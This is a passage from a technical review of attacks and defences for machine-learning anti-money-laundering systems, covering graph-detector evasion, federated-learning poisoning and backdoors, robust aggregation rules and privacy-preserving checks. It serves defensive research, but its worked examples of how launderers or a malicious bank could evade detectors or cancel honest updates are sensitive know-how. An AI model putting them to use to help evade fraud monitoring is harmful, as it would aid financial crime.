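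Adversarial training worked well within these limits. After training against an attacker who moved 20% of illicit payments, the model lost about as much performance at the 50% budget as the model without adversarial training lost to random redirection. Its PR-AUC without an attack changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. On the data with more crime, training against a 10% attacker protected the model less, so the finding from the artificial graphs that training against a tiny attack is enough did not carry over. The results come from one trained model per data set, so small differences are uncertain.

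The defence is also untested against attacks that change amounts, split payments or add accounts. The test data was synthetic, and *TransXion* (2026) warns that benchmarks with predictable laundering patterns can make detectors look more robust than they are.

### What full knowledge would require

To carry out this attack, a launderer would need a copy of the model, payment records for everyone in the graph, and a list of the accounts involved in laundering. An insider or supplier might provide the model. The launderer knows the laundering network's own payments but not those of strangers, which also affect the scores.

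AMLgentex defends publishing its simulator on similar grounds. It considers the risk of misuse minimal because criminals cannot see a bank's detection system, labelling practices or risk thresholds. Jensen and colleagues' study of a Danish bank found no clear sign that launderers knew even the bank's fixed alert thresholds.

The experiments partly support this view, because random redirection, which needs no knowledge of the model, did much less harm in the tests limited to criminals' payments. But real launderers would not act at random. Even if they knew nothing about the model, they could, for instance, avoid sending money back to its starting point. Heijmans and colleagues did not test an attacker with partial knowledge, so the danger from a careful but poorly informed launderer is unknown.

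They describe their results as an upper bound on the harm weaker attackers could do. This bound holds only for the kinds of changes they allowed. A less informed launderer who also opened new accounts might do more harm.

### Gangs that add records to the graph

In *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2025, first released in 2024), Choi, Kim and Whang studied attackers who add records to a graph instead of rerouting its existing connections. Their program, MonTi, helps a gang hide its existing fraudulent records by creating new records around them. It chooses the new records' features and connections together, and gives some of them more connections than others.

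The researchers call this a black-box attack because the gang does not know the target model. But the gang has the original graph and some of the labels, and trains a surrogate model on them, so it knows far more than most bank customers could.

The records are news articles, online reviews and medical insurance claims, not bank payments. The table shows the share of the gangs' fraudulent records that three specialised fraud detectors classified as genuine, before and after the attack. The surrogate was a simpler, general-purpose graph model.

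| Data | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 48% → 88% | 56% → 89% | 22% → 41% |
| Online reviews | 30% → 56% | 59% → 94% | 28% → 30% |
| Medical insurance claims | 16% → 19% | 16% → 20% | 16% → 27% |

For two of the three detectors, the attack did the least harm on the insurance claims, which are the closest of the three datasets to financial fraud. Some detectors missed about half of the fraud even before any attack, so they are a poor basis for judging a bank's model.

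Larger gangs gained more from the attack. On the news data, it raised CARE-GNN's miss rate from 48% to 59% in neighbourhoods of at most ten records, and from 55% to 99% in neighbourhoods of more than 1,000. GAGA, which combines neighbouring records in groups, resisted better but still missed 56% in the largest neighbourhoods. Choi and colleagues suggest that detectors should examine how the records around a suspect divide into groups, and that adversarial training might help, but they tested neither defence.

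A launderer would find this attack harder at a bank, where each new account has to pass identity checks and each new connection requires a payment. Connections in MonTi also have no direction, whereas a launderer can send money to an honest customer but can't easily make that customer send money back. A bank that adapts the test should limit the number of new accounts, charge the attacker for each payment, and let only the attacker's accounts send money.

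### When one bank sees only part of the network

Heijmans and colleagues gave their model the payments of every bank in the data, but no real bank can see all of these payments. If accounts A, B, C and D from the earlier example are at four different banks, each bank sees only the following.

| Bank of | Before the redirection | After the redirection |
|---|---|---|
| A | A→B, C→A | A→B |
| B | A→B, B→C, D→B | A→B, B→C, D→B |
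| C | B→C, C→A | B→C, C→D |
| D | D→B | D→B, C→D |

No bank sees a complete cycle before or after the attack, so a monitor that counts three-payment cycles would report zero at all four banks. B's bank would see no change. The launderers could avoid detection here without attacking the model.

*GARG-AML against Smurfing* (Deprez, Baesens and colleagues, 2025) found that the largest bank in the small IBM data set could see, on average, only 7% of the accounts two transfers away from its customers. The 50 largest banks together could see 42%. A second layer in a graph model would therefore have little data to use at a single bank. Missing payments can also make honest customers look suspicious (*Networked Markets, Fragmented Data*, 2025).

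Deprez and colleagues found no evidence that the limited view made their own detection method worse. The method scores how closely the payments around an account resemble smurfing through intermediaries. For the 50 banks, it ranked laundering accounts above others about equally well with the full network (0.669) and the partial one (0.670), where 0.5 is chance. For the single bank, it was no better than chance on the full network in the only test with enough cases, so there was little performance to lose. The researchers suggest that many laundering patterns involve only one transfer, which the bank still sees. The banks in the data are also unrealistic, numbering more than 30,000 with a median of four customers each.

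Other experiments found that models performed worse when banks did not pool their payments. Altman and colleagues compared three arrangements for the 30 busiest banks in two larger data sets. Banks generally did better with a shared model than with separate ones, but they improved more when they also pooled their payments into one graph. AMLgentex simulated 12 banks with 100,000 accounts and found that training a model together without pooling payments helped only slightly. A shared model combines what each bank has learned, but it does not supply the connections missing from each bank's own data.

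A bank can account for its partial view of the network by running the attack on only the payments it would see. It would take synthetic data, keep only the payments involving its customers, and recalculate every feature from those. The simulated launderer could then redirect money to accounts at other banks, where the bank would lose sight of it after one payment. Comparing the result with the same attack on the full network would show how much protection the bank loses by working alone. The test needs a large data set, because the largest bank in the small IBM data set sees only 146 laundering payments.

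### Matching two halves of a pattern

In *Towards Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering Among Financial Institutions*, Tian, Gong and colleagues (2025) developed a way for two institutions to find a shared laundering pattern without exchanging their full payment graphs. The method detects money that spreads out from an account at one institution and gathers in an account at the other. Each institution sees only its own half of this pattern, which can look normal.

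The first institution traces money forward from each of its accounts and lists the transfers through which it reaches the second. The second traces money backwards from each of its accounts and lists the transfers through which it arrived. If two lists largely match, the accounts may be the two ends of one scheme. The measure of similarity is

number of transfers on both lists / number of transfers on either list.

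If each list has six transfers and five are on both, the similarity is 5/7, or about 0.71. The institutions compare compact codes computed from the lists, so they do not have to exchange the lists.

Tian and colleagues tested this method on payments from Alipay, a Chinese payment platform, and E-Commerce Bank. After cleaning, the data had about 49 million accounts and 34 million transactions. They checked a random sample of 100 groups that the method flagged. In 59, more than half of the accounts had been recognised as illicit, and another 39 contained at least one such account. The other two were judged not to be laundering groups. The evidence is unusually good because the payments are real, but it does not show how many groups the method missed.

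The researchers did not test the method against launderers who try to evade it. Redirecting a few transfers would probably not avoid detection. Suppose 20 transfers link the two ends, and the institutions flag any similarity of at least 0.3, one of the thresholds in the synthetic tests. The launderers would have to redirect 15 of the 20 to unrelated accounts at the second institution to avoid being flagged. Sending the money through a third bank would be easier, because the transfers leaving the first institution would no longer be the ones arriving at the second. Very small groups would also escape, since the method ignores lists with fewer than about four to seven transfers.

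Two banks would also need legal permission to use it. The codes reveal less than raw payments do, but the banks compute them from the accounts of customers who are not under suspicion, and the existing routes for sharing information mainly cover suspects.

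## Limiting the influence of a malicious bank in shared training

The method Tian and colleagues tested on Alipay payments can find laundering that neither institution would see alone, but only if both compute their codes honestly. Every form of collaboration depends on similar trust. A bank that joins a shared system benefits from what the other members know, but their mistakes can also influence its decisions. One of those members may unknowingly have an intruder in its systems or a bribed analyst on its staff.

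### Who can insert bad data and who could notice

Banks can pool their records in one database, exchange alerts about particular customers, or train a model together through federated learning. They can also use encrypted queries, which let one bank ask whether others know anything about an account without any of them revealing their records.

| Arrangement | What a malicious member can do | Who could notice |
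|---|---|---|
| Pooled records | Add false payments or labels, or leave records out | The operator, by comparing members' records |
| Exchanged alerts | Send a false warning, or keep quiet about a guilty customer | The recipient, for false warnings; probably nobody, for silence |
| Federated learning | Send a corrupted update | The operator, if it can read single updates |
| Encrypted queries | Give a false answer | The bank that asked, but only after the account causes trouble |

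Pooling transaction records gives a malicious bank the most direct access to the training data, but it also lets defenders see the most. A payment between two members appears in both banks' records, so if bank A reports sending €9,000 to bank B and B has no record of it, the operator can ask why. In federated learning, the operator receives updates that contain thousands of numbers but no payments, so it can't check them against another bank's records.

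False alerts and false answers do less damage at first because each concerns one customer, but they can later end up in a model's training data. If one bank sends a false warning to five others and each reports the customer because of it, five training sets gain a wrong label. The label then looks reliable because the banks agree.

### What banks have built so far

Five Dutch banks set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) in 2020 to search their combined payments for money laundering. In 2025 it was winding down to redesign its model for the EU's new anti-money-laundering rules, according to FinTech Global's *Breaking AML barriers with federated learning*. The article relays the views of Consilient, which sells federated learning, a competitor to this kind of pooling. The explanation is still plausible, because the new rules on partnerships mainly allow banks to share information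 about higher-risk customers, while a search of combined payments includes many people who are not under suspicion.

In May 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, announced a trial in which five banks pool past transactions to train scam-detection models. MAS describes using hashing, a one-way calculation that replaces data such as an account number with a code. If every bank uses the same calculation, an inspector can still follow an account from bank to bank. MAS will delete all the data when the trial ends, which protects customers, but nobody could then trace a model's mistake to the records that caused it. MAS will begin a study in early 2027 to design an industry-wide system, as Zaidi reported in *Singapore working towards industry-wide AI system to detect scams across banks* (2026).

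MAS launched COSMIC, another Singaporean system for exchanging alerts, in April 2024 with six large banks, which share information voluntarily in the first phase (MAS, 2024). They may share it only when a customer shows enough warning signs to meet set thresholds, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime*. The platform covers misuse of companies, misuse of trade finance, and payments that help spread weapons of mass destruction. MAS plans to add more large banks and more kinds of crime by about 2028, according to Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026).

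Since the launch, the banks have filed additional suspicious transaction reports and closed a "significant number" of suspicious accounts, Fintech News Singapore reports. False warnings would also lead to more reports and closures, so these results don't show how accurate the warnings are. MAS says members need to become confident that the others will keep shared information safe. They also have to trust that the information is true and that a member isn't protecting a client by withholding information, which would not look unusual because sharing is voluntary.

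Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, has tried encrypted queries and federated learning with 13 banks and more than 10 million test transactions. In one trial, banks checked intelligence on suspicious accounts with one another in real time, according to the AMLP Forum's *Swift with 13 global banks develop AI driven privacy focused tools*. In the other, they trained a fraud model together, which Swift reported was twice as good at finding known frauds as a model trained at one bank. This result is weak evidence of resistance to a malicious member, since an attack that hid one kind of fraud would barely change the total number of frauds found.

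### Pooled and federated training compared in Project Aurora

In Project Aurora, the BIS compared several arrangements on the same simulated data, which covered two months of payments among 155,250 people and companies at 29 institutions in six countries. The team added laundering schemes lasting up to 14 days each, which moved money through layers of accounts or split it into sums below reporting thresholds.

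The team first tried to protect the pooled data with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, but the encrypted files were too large to process. It then encrypted only the details that identify people and added random noise to the payments.

| Arrangement | Launderers found | Fall in false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules at each institution | Up to 25% | Baseline |
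| Machine learning at each institution, no cooperation | More than twice as many as the rules | About 40% |
| Records pooled within each country | About 60% | Close to 80% |
| Records pooled across borders | About 75% | About 80% |
| Records pooled within countries, federated learning between them | About 70% | Over 75% |
| Federated learning between all institutions | Slightly under 70% | About 40% |

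Full federated learning cut false alerts by only about as much as machine learning did without cooperation. BIS is also unclear about how many launderers federated learning found. The detailed results put the figure slightly under 70%, but the summary says it found twice as many as the rules did, which would be about 50% and no better than the institutions managed alone. Comparing a shared model with fixed rules overstates its benefit, so a bank should compare it with its own machine learning before accepting the risk of other members' updates.

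All 29 institutions in the simulation were honest, and their data was complete and in the same format. BIS lists the trustworthiness of participants as a challenge for federated learning, but it did not test what a dishonest participant could do. A second phase is meant to include trials with real data. When BIS last updated the project's page in July 2025, it listed that phase as ongoing and invited organisations to submit case studies, but had posted no results.

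### Federated averaging and one bad update

The standard way to combine updates is federated averaging. If bank k has n_k records and sends the update Δ_k, the server computes

new model = old model + Σ (n_k / n) · Δ_k,

where n is the total number of records at all the banks. A bank with a tenth of the records has a tenth of the influence on each of the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

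Suppose ten banks of equal size train a fraud model, and one of its weights controls how much a new payee raises the score. Nine banks find that new payees are riskier than the model assumes, and each sends +1 for this weight. The tenth bank sends −9. The average is

(9 · 1 − 9) / 10 = 0,

so the model learns nothing from the nine honest banks. If the tenth bank had sent −19, the average would be −1, and the model would start to treat new payees as safer. Plain averaging puts no limit on how far one member can move the result.

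The smaller a malicious bank's share of the records, the more extreme the number it must send to cancel the others. If the other banks each send 1, a bank with 1% of the records would need to send −99, which an operator might notice. But the server usually relies on each bank to report its own record count. If nine honest banks have a million records each and the tenth falsely claims nine million, it gets half the influence and can cancel the others by sending −1, which is no larger in magnitude than their numbers. The operator can prevent this by capping each bank's share or by checking the reported counts against what it knows about each bank's size.

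### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits one member's influence. Researchers call a participant that may send anything "Byzantine", whether it is malicious or broken, and design the rules to tolerate a certain number of such participants.

Because there are ten banks, an even number, the median for each weight is the average of the two middle values. Here both are +1, so the −9 has no effect.

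The trimmed mean sorts the values, discards a fixed number at each end and averages the rest. If it discards one at each end, it removes the −9 and one of the +1s, and the remaining eight average +1.

Krum looks at whole updates instead of single weights. It assumes that honest updates resemble one another and picks the one that lies closest to its neighbours. With n banks, of which up to f may be malicious, it gives each update the score

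score(k) = sum of ‖Δ_k − Δ_j‖² over the n − f − 2 updates j nearest to k,

where ‖Δ_k − Δ_j‖ is the distance between two updates. The update with the lowest score becomes the group's update. For ten banks and f = 1, each score uses the seven nearest neighbours. An honest bank has seven neighbours that also sent +1, so its score is 0. The malicious bank is 10 away from everybody, and its score is 7 · 10² = 700.

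Krum needs at least 2f + 3 participants, because otherwise malicious banks could get good scores just by matching one another. Suppose two of five banks are malicious and send identical updates. Each score uses only 5 − 2 − 2 = 1 neighbour, so the two malicious updates match perfectly and Krum may select one of them. With seven banks, each score uses three neighbours. At least two of a malicious bank's three neighbours are then honest, so its update has to be close to theirs to be selected. Under this condition, ten banks can tolerate three malicious members, and a group of six, the number that started COSMIC, could tolerate one.

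### When the unusual update is correct

Now suppose that all ten banks are honest. Nine have seen nothing new and send 0 for some weight, while the tenth has found a new laundering scheme and sends 5. The average is 0.5, which would start to teach the shared model about the scheme, but the median used as a defence is 0, so the model learns nothing from the tenth bank's discovery.

The next table compares the rules on both examples. The last row uses a simpler limit, clipping every value to between −1 and +1 before averaging.

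| Rule | Nine banks send +1, a malicious one sends −9 | Nine banks send 0, an honest one sends 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 0.5 |
| Median | 1 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, one discarded at each end | 1 | 0 |
| Krum, f = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average after capping | 0.8 | 0.1 |

None of these rules can distinguish the honest 5 from a malicious one, because the numbers don't show why a bank sent them. Capping is a compromise that lets the attacker remove a fifth of what the honest banks learned and incorporates the discovery slowly. If the bank keeps sending 5, the weight reaches 1 after ten rounds, but a patient attacker can also shift the weight gradually in this way.

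The trimmed mean keeps a discovery only if the number of banks that made it exceeds the number of values discarded at each end. If two of ten banks send 5, the rest send 0, and the rule discards one value at each end, the result is 5/8, or about 0.63. If it discards three at each end, a scheme must appear at four or more banks to affect the shared model. This defense would therefore protect a laundering network that limited a new method to three banks.

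Krum throws away even more, because it uses only one bank's update in each round and ignores the other nine. Each round therefore draws on only one bank's customer data, even though the banks joined to learn from one another.

### Why banks lose more than phones do

Much of the work on federated learning is designed for phones, which can train a shared keyboard model on what people type. *The Role of Federated Learning in Improving Financial Security* (Kennedy, Hilal and Momeni, 2025) distinguishes that kind of system from one shared by a few institutions. Robust rules suit phones better. A server that discards one phone in a million loses little, because thousands of other people probably type in much the same way. Discarding one bank in ten may remove every example of a particular crime. A median would erase patterns that only a few members share in either system, but a missed laundering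 scheme matters more than a poor word suggestion.

Banks' customers also differ more. One bank may serve students, another shipping companies and a third migrants who send money home, so their honest updates can point in opposite directions, which makes a malicious update harder to detect. Suppose nine honest banks send −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The median is 1. A malicious tenth bank that sends −3 lowers it to 0.5, and the value doesn't look suspicious because an honest bank sent the same one. If the nine honest banks had all sent 1, the tenth bank could not have moved the median.

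Because crime is rare, honest banks' updates vary even when their customers are alike. FinRegLab's *Federated Machine Learning in Anti-Financial Crime Processes* (2020) gives the example of an institution that has ten cases of some illicit activity, while the whole group has 500. An average over ten cases has about seven times the random error of an average over 500. An honest bank's update may therefore look unusual because of chance variation in its few cases.

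Whether a robust rule helps depends on how the 500 cases are distributed among the banks. If 50 banks have ten cases each, their updates will tend to agree, and the rule can remove a malicious one with little harm to the model. If two banks have most of the cases, the rule will treat the banks with the most useful data as the likely attackers.

### Experiments with malicious participants

Nayak (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation*, tested a robust aggregation rule on a simulated task meant to resemble fraud detection at banks and risk scoring at hospitals. The synthetic data had 12,000 records, 24 features and two classes, with about 30% of records in the rarer class. Twenty institutions, each with a different mix of the two classes, trained a model for 60 rounds. Five of them (25%) were malicious, and in every round they computed an honest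 update, reversed its sign and doubled it.

The robust rule was a trimmed mean that discarded the six highest and six lowest of the 20 values for each weight. In two of the tests, each institution also limited the size of its update and added random noise for differential privacy. The table gives the F1 score for the rarer class.

| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 84.1% | 0.722 |
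| Plain average, under attack | 67.7% | 0.030 |
| Plain average with privacy noise, under attack | 66.3% | 0.024 |
| Trimmed mean, under attack | 76.7% | 0.393 |
| Trimmed mean with privacy noise, under attack | 65.1% | 0.119 |

The trimmed mean recovered a little over half of the original F1 score, but adding the noise removed most of that gain. Nayak points out that the combined method still scored four times as high as the plain average. However, it was less accurate than a model that never flags anything, which would be right about 70% of the time on this data.

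The trimmed mean's own loss is probably related to differences between institutions. If all five malicious values for a weight are at the low end, the rule removes them along with the lowest honest value and the six highest honest values. It then averages the second- to ninth-lowest of the 15 honest values, which skews the result in the attackers' direction. This would do no harm if the honest values were all the same.

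The noise was also at least as large as the typical change to each weight. Nayak limited each update to a length of 3 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 to every weight. A model with 24 inputs and a constant has at least 25 weights, so an update of length 3 has a typical size of at most 3/√25 = 0.6 per weight. The trimmed mean was therefore sorting largely random values.

Even with all this noise, the privacy guarantee was rather weak. The paper's approximate formula gives an ε of about 9.3, which allows one institution's participation to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 11,000. The actual guarantee may be weaker still, because the formula assumes that each institution takes part in only one round in 20, whereas the described procedure uses every institution in every round.

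Nayak also varied the share of malicious institutions. Up to about 20%, both the plain average and the trimmed mean stayed close to their accuracy without an attack. At 35%, the plain average's accuracy fell to 32%. Much of that drop occurs because the malicious updates outweigh the honest ones. If 13 honest institutions each send +1 and seven malicious ones each send −2, the total is −1, and the model learns the opposite of what the honest institutions found. This attack reverses the total once more than a third of the institutions are malicious. The trimmed mean began to fail near 30%, as expected, because it could remove only six attackers.

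A single malicious bank would therefore achieve little with such a crude attack in a group of ten, but would be enough to reach the tipping point in a group of three.

The results transfer poorly to real payments. On average, each institution had 480 training records, about 144 of them from the rarer class. If only 0.1% of the records were fraudulent, as in many payment data sets, most institutions would have had no fraud to learn from. The malicious institutions also aimed to ruin the whole model, whereas a criminal would rather hide one kind of payment. Nayak leaves for future work attackers who adapt to the defence or coordinate with one another.

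*FedGuard*, a design for shared AML training, combines statistical filtering with a reputation score for each participant, so that a bank's past updates affect how much its next one counts. It reports cutting the success rate of model poisoning by more than 70% compared with undefended systems. A 70% cut would leave a success rate of 27% if the starting rate were 90%, but 3% if it were 10%. Reputation scores are also weak against an attacker who hacks a participating bank, because the attacker inherits a reputation that the bank may have built over years of good updates.

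Neither experiment measures how much the robust rule hinders other banks from learning a laundering pattern that only one honest bank has seen. A group of banks could measure this with synthetic data by giving one simulated bank the only examples of a pattern. With no attacker present, they would then compare the other banks' recall on that pattern under the plain average and under the robust rule.

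### Backdoors that stay within the normal range

Robust rules work best against updates that stand out, and a backdoor update does not have to stand out. Nayak cites earlier work by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, in which a single malicious participant planted a backdoor that survived plain averaging. Attackers commonly do this by enlarging the malicious update so that it outweighs the others. The median or the trimmed mean would remove much of such an update.

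*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that attackers can plant backdoors in a shared model by changing each weight only slightly, so that every value stays within the range of the honest ones. Attackers who controlled 20% of the participants did this to models that recognised handwritten digits and small photographs, without lowering accuracy on ordinary images. The attack got past robust aggregation rules, including Krum and the trimmed mean.

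For example, suppose a model has 10,000 weights, and honest updates vary independently in each weight around their average, with a standard deviation of σ. An honest update is then about √10,000 · σ = 100σ from the average. If the attacker sends the average shifted by 0.3σ in every weight, the malicious update is only √10,000 · 0.3σ = 30σ from the average. It is closer to the average than the honest updates are, so Krum would select it over them.

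The small shifts still add up because the attacker chooses their direction. If the score of a payment with the trigger depends equally on all 10,000 weights, the shifts change it by 10,000 · 0.3σ = 3,000σ. The honest banks' random deviations mostly cancel, so they change the score by only about 100σ.

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang et al., 2020) describes backdoors aimed at rare inputs that hardly appear in the honest participants' training or test data, so few honest updates counteract them. This should worry banks, because a laundering network can look for a combination of business type, country and payment method that few members ever see. A genuine discovery about such a rare combination is also easy to lose in shared training.

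These experiments used images and text, and attacking a bank would be harder in some ways. An attacker needs to know roughly what the honest updates look like, and one bank's customers are a poor guide to another's. The attacker would also have to keep sending corrupted updates, because most backdoors fade once the updates stop, as Vassilev and colleagues report. But in a group of five banks, one hacked member would reach the 20% that Baruch and colleagues needed.

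### Contracts and known members

One counterargument is that banks are unlikely to attack each other. A banking group knows its members, which hold licences, sign contracts, and can be sued or expelled. A phone network, by contrast, has to admit strangers, and an attacker may be able to register thousands of false devices. Kennedy and colleagues describe the members of banking groups as "trusted institutions", and many designs start from the same assumption.

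This is a good argument against deliberate sabotage by a bank's management, but a much weaker one against a hacker or a bribed employee, who did not sign the contract and would not lose the licence. It also depends on somebody finding the attack and proving who was responsible. If the chance of being caught is 1%, a €50 million penalty is an expected loss of only €500,000, and the chance may be even lower for a backdoor that looks like an ordinary update.

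Contracts are more useful if they help the group investigate. They can require each bank to keep its model updates and dated copies of its training data, allow an independent inspector in, and tell the other banks about any break-in. The inspector would still need a legal basis for seeing the records, particularly for an AML model.

In a small group of banks, the operator can also ask about an unusual update before discarding it, which would be impossible with a million phone users. In the earlier example, the operator can set the 5 aside for a round and ask the bank what it has found. The bank could describe the pattern without naming customers, as far as the secrecy rules allow, and the other banks could search their own payments for it. If two of them find it, the operator has good reason to accept the update.

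To check whether a bank is harming the shared model, the group can train ten extra models, each leaving out a different bank, and let every member test them on its own trusted data. If several members catch more fraud involving a certain country whenever bank J is left out, J's updates deserve a closer look. The test takes about ten times the computing and will miss a backdoor if its trigger appears in no member's test data. It also can't show that a fraud pattern found by only one bank is useful, because no other bank has cases to test it on.

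Leaving out a suspect bank during an investigation may reduce the shared model's accuracy only slightly. Kennedy and colleagues describe a study of mortgage defaults with 14 simulated lenders, in which the shared model was about 99% accurate even without the largest contributors, compared with about 95% for models trained at single lenders. They treat this result as an optimistic upper limit. The loss may be greater in laundering detection, because one bank may have the only examples of a new scheme, whereas every lender sees mortgage defaults. An excluded bank can still use its own model alongside the shared one to catch the scheme while the other banks decide whether to trust its contributions.

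Secure aggregation prevents the operator from seeing each bank's update separately, so the operator cannot apply the median, the trimmed mean or Krum, or question a bank about an odd update.

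## Checking model updates that nobody is allowed to read

Robust rules have to compare the members' updates, but secure aggregation hides those updates to protect customers. *Giskard* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) describes the two aims as "fundamentally in tension".

Cryptographers have found ways to check some properties of an update without reading it. These checks can show that an update is small or similar to the others, but not that the bank that sent it is honest.

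### What an update reveals about customers

Suppose a bank trains a logistic regression on a single payment of £400 that turned out to be fraud. The model receives the amount as log(1 + 400), or about 5.99. Training changes the weight for each input x_j in proportion to

(p − y) · x_j,

where p is the model's fraud score and y is the label, 1 for fraud and 0 for genuine. It changes the model's constant term in proportion to p − y alone. If the score was 0.2, these values are about −4.80 for the amount and −0.8 for the constant. Anyone who sees the update can divide one by the other, get 5.99 and work back to £400. The minus sign also reveals the label, because p − y is negative only for fraud. In an AML model, the sign could reveal that the bank had reported the customer.

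Simple division fails when an update mixes many payments, so attackers use a search called gradient inversion. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. The attacker invents records, calculates the update they would produce, and measures how far it is from the real one. The attacker adjusts the records to reduce that distance and repeats the process until the two updates nearly match. The search needs a copy of the model, which the server already has. It works best on updates from early in training.

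*DPxFin* (Kanagavelu, Nepal and colleagues, 2026) tested an inversion attack designed for tabular data against a shared AML model trained on the synthetic IBM data. With 64 payments in a batch, the attack was 92.9% accurate. Some fields are easy to guess (every payment has the same year, for example), and the paper doesn't report how accurate guessing alone would be. An update computed from a million payments should reveal much less about any one of them.

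### How masks hide an update

Secure aggregation prevents inversion of a single bank's update. Each pair of banks shares a mask, which one bank adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the masks cancel and only the total is readable. Suppose banks A, B and C want to send 2, 3 and −20 for one weight. A and B share a mask of 7, A and C share a mask of 4, and B and C share a mask of 9. C subtracts both of its masks from −20 and gets −33, which becomes 67 because the arithmetic wraps around at 100, as a clock does at 12.

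| Bank | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +7 + 4 | 13 |
| B | 3 | −7 + 9 | 5 |
| C | −20 | −4 − 9 | 67 |
| Total | −15 | 0 | 85, which stands for −15 |

The server treats totals of 50 or more as negative, so it reads 85 as −15. Real masks come from the whole range of possible numbers, which makes each masked number look random.

The total of −15 may look odd, but the server can't determine who caused it. Bank A could have sent −20, or each of the three banks could honestly have sent −5.

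The masks also protect less in a small group. If A and B share their updates with each other, they can subtract them from the total and learn C's. In a group of ten, nine banks would have to do this to learn the tenth's update.

### Proving that a hidden update is small

A zero-knowledge proof lets a bank show that a hidden number meets a condition without revealing anything else about it. The bank first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the number but keeps it secret. It then proves that the committed number meets the condition.

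Suppose the group requires every update u to lie between −5 and 5. A bank can prove that a hidden number is between 0 and 15 by committing to four binary digits, then proving that each is 0 or 1 and that together they make up the number. If it does this for both u + 5 and 5 − u, then u must be between −5 and 5. Bank C can't produce the proof for −20, because u + 5 would be −15.

But C can send −5 with a valid proof. The total is then 2 + 3 − 5 = 0, so the model learns nothing from the two honest banks. The limit reduces the damage, since the total would otherwise have been −15, but it doesn't stop the attack.

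Ma, Guo and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind, called *Armadillo*, partly at J.P. Morgan. They guarantee that malicious participants can affect the total "only by misreporting their private inputs in a pre-defined legitimate range". Armadillo also removes a participant who submits an invalid proof and continues the round, whereas some earlier systems had to abandon it, which let a single participant halt training at any time.

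The overhead is moderate. Each participant needs about three seconds of computing for a model with 1,000 weights and 18 seconds for one with 16,000. With 1,000 participants, the server spends less than five seconds computing and about 12 seconds waiting for messages. In the closest earlier system, the server would wait 90 to 130 seconds because there are more rounds of messages. The waiting times come from a simulation of devices that often disconnect, so a few banks with reliable servers would probably wait less.

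Most of the computing goes into proving that each weight is within its limit, which takes 14 seconds for 16,000 weights. Proving a limit on the overall length of the update takes about 1.3 seconds. The backdoor described by Baruch and colleagues could pass both checks because it shifts each weight only slightly.

The group also has to choose the limit without seeing honest members' updates. Some systems set it using public data, which may not resemble the members' customer data.

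### Trying an update on other banks' records

*SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025, some of them at Visa Research) checks how well an update performs instead of how large it is. It uses multi-party computation, in which several computers each hold a meaningless fragment of the data and together calculate only an agreed result. Here, that result is the accuracy of one participant's model on another's private records. The system then gives less weight to updates that perform badly.

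SLVR did up to 50% better than earlier methods against attackers who knew about the defence, in tests on a standard set of small photographs. In the three-bank example, it might catch C's −5 if that update made the model miss frauds in A's and B's records. It would miss a backdoor whose trigger appears in no other bank's records, and it could not confirm a discovery that only one bank has made. Retraining the model without each bank in turn has the same limits. SLVR also assumes that only a small share of participants are malicious, such as 10%. In a group of three to nine banks, a single malicious member exceeds that share.

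### Running robust rules on encrypted updates

*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) uses homomorphic encryption to run Krum and the trimmed mean on hidden updates. Comparing encrypted numbers is slow, so the system multiplies every update by the same secret random number r, and the servers decrypt only the differences between the multiplied updates.

In the three-bank example with r = 7, the servers would see these values:

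- A minus B: 7 · (2 − 3) = −7
- A minus C: 7 · (2 + 20) = 154
- B minus C: 7 · (3 + 20) = 161

They can tell that C's update is far from the other two without knowing what anyone sent, so they could still ask C for an explanation before discarding the update.

This design probably reveals more than it appears to. A server that colluded with A and B would know that their updates differ by −1. Because it would see −7, it could work out that r is 7 and then calculate that C had sent −20. As Kasyap and colleagues describe the design, a single server that sees the differences and knows two banks' updates would be enough to expose the other banks' updates, although they say that updates stay private as long as at least one server is honest.

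With two servers and a model of 100,000 weights, ten participants generate 61 MB of traffic for the trimmed mean and 110 MB for Krum, which is small for a group of banks. With 200 participants, the traffic rises to 5.9 GB and 26 GB because the servers have to compare far more pairs. Applying a size limit, which older systems also support, takes about one second of computing on a model with 818,000 weights, compared with 79 minutes for an earlier system called RoFL. The researchers ran everything on one machine, so these times don't include real network delays.

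Ma and colleagues object to designs with several servers because one organisation often owns them all and could combine their data. That objection is weaker for banks, since two competitors, or a bank and a central bank, could each run a server.

Touat and colleagues find a median by counting. The participants' computers jointly count how many updates are at or below a given number, without revealing which updates were counted. If the updates are 2, 3 and −20, one is at or below 0, so the median must be higher. All three are at or below 4, two are at or below 2, and one is at or below 1, so the median is above 1 and no higher than 2.

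The system adds noise to each count for differential privacy, which works better with many participants than with a few banks. For six queries about one weight and a fairly weak privacy guarantee (an ε of about 8), the paper's formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 1.7. That would be negligible among the million participants in the largest test, but among ten banks it could easily change a count of four to six and move the median.

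*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against a dishonest operator. The operator reads every update, excludes those that point in a different direction from the rest, and publishes a proof that it followed this rule. Members can check the proof without seeing one another's updates or learning who was excluded, which also gives an attacker less feedback.

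The method first scales all updates to the same length. In the example they become 1, 1 and −1, so C's update points in the opposite direction to the total and the operator drops it. The filter would also remove C's −5, which passes the size proof. Across the attacks tested, the average loss of accuracy was below 4%, and creating and checking the proofs took minutes. The researchers chose this rule partly because a median requires sorting, which takes a lot of computation to prove. However, the members have to let the operator read their updates.

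### Secure hardware and smaller groups

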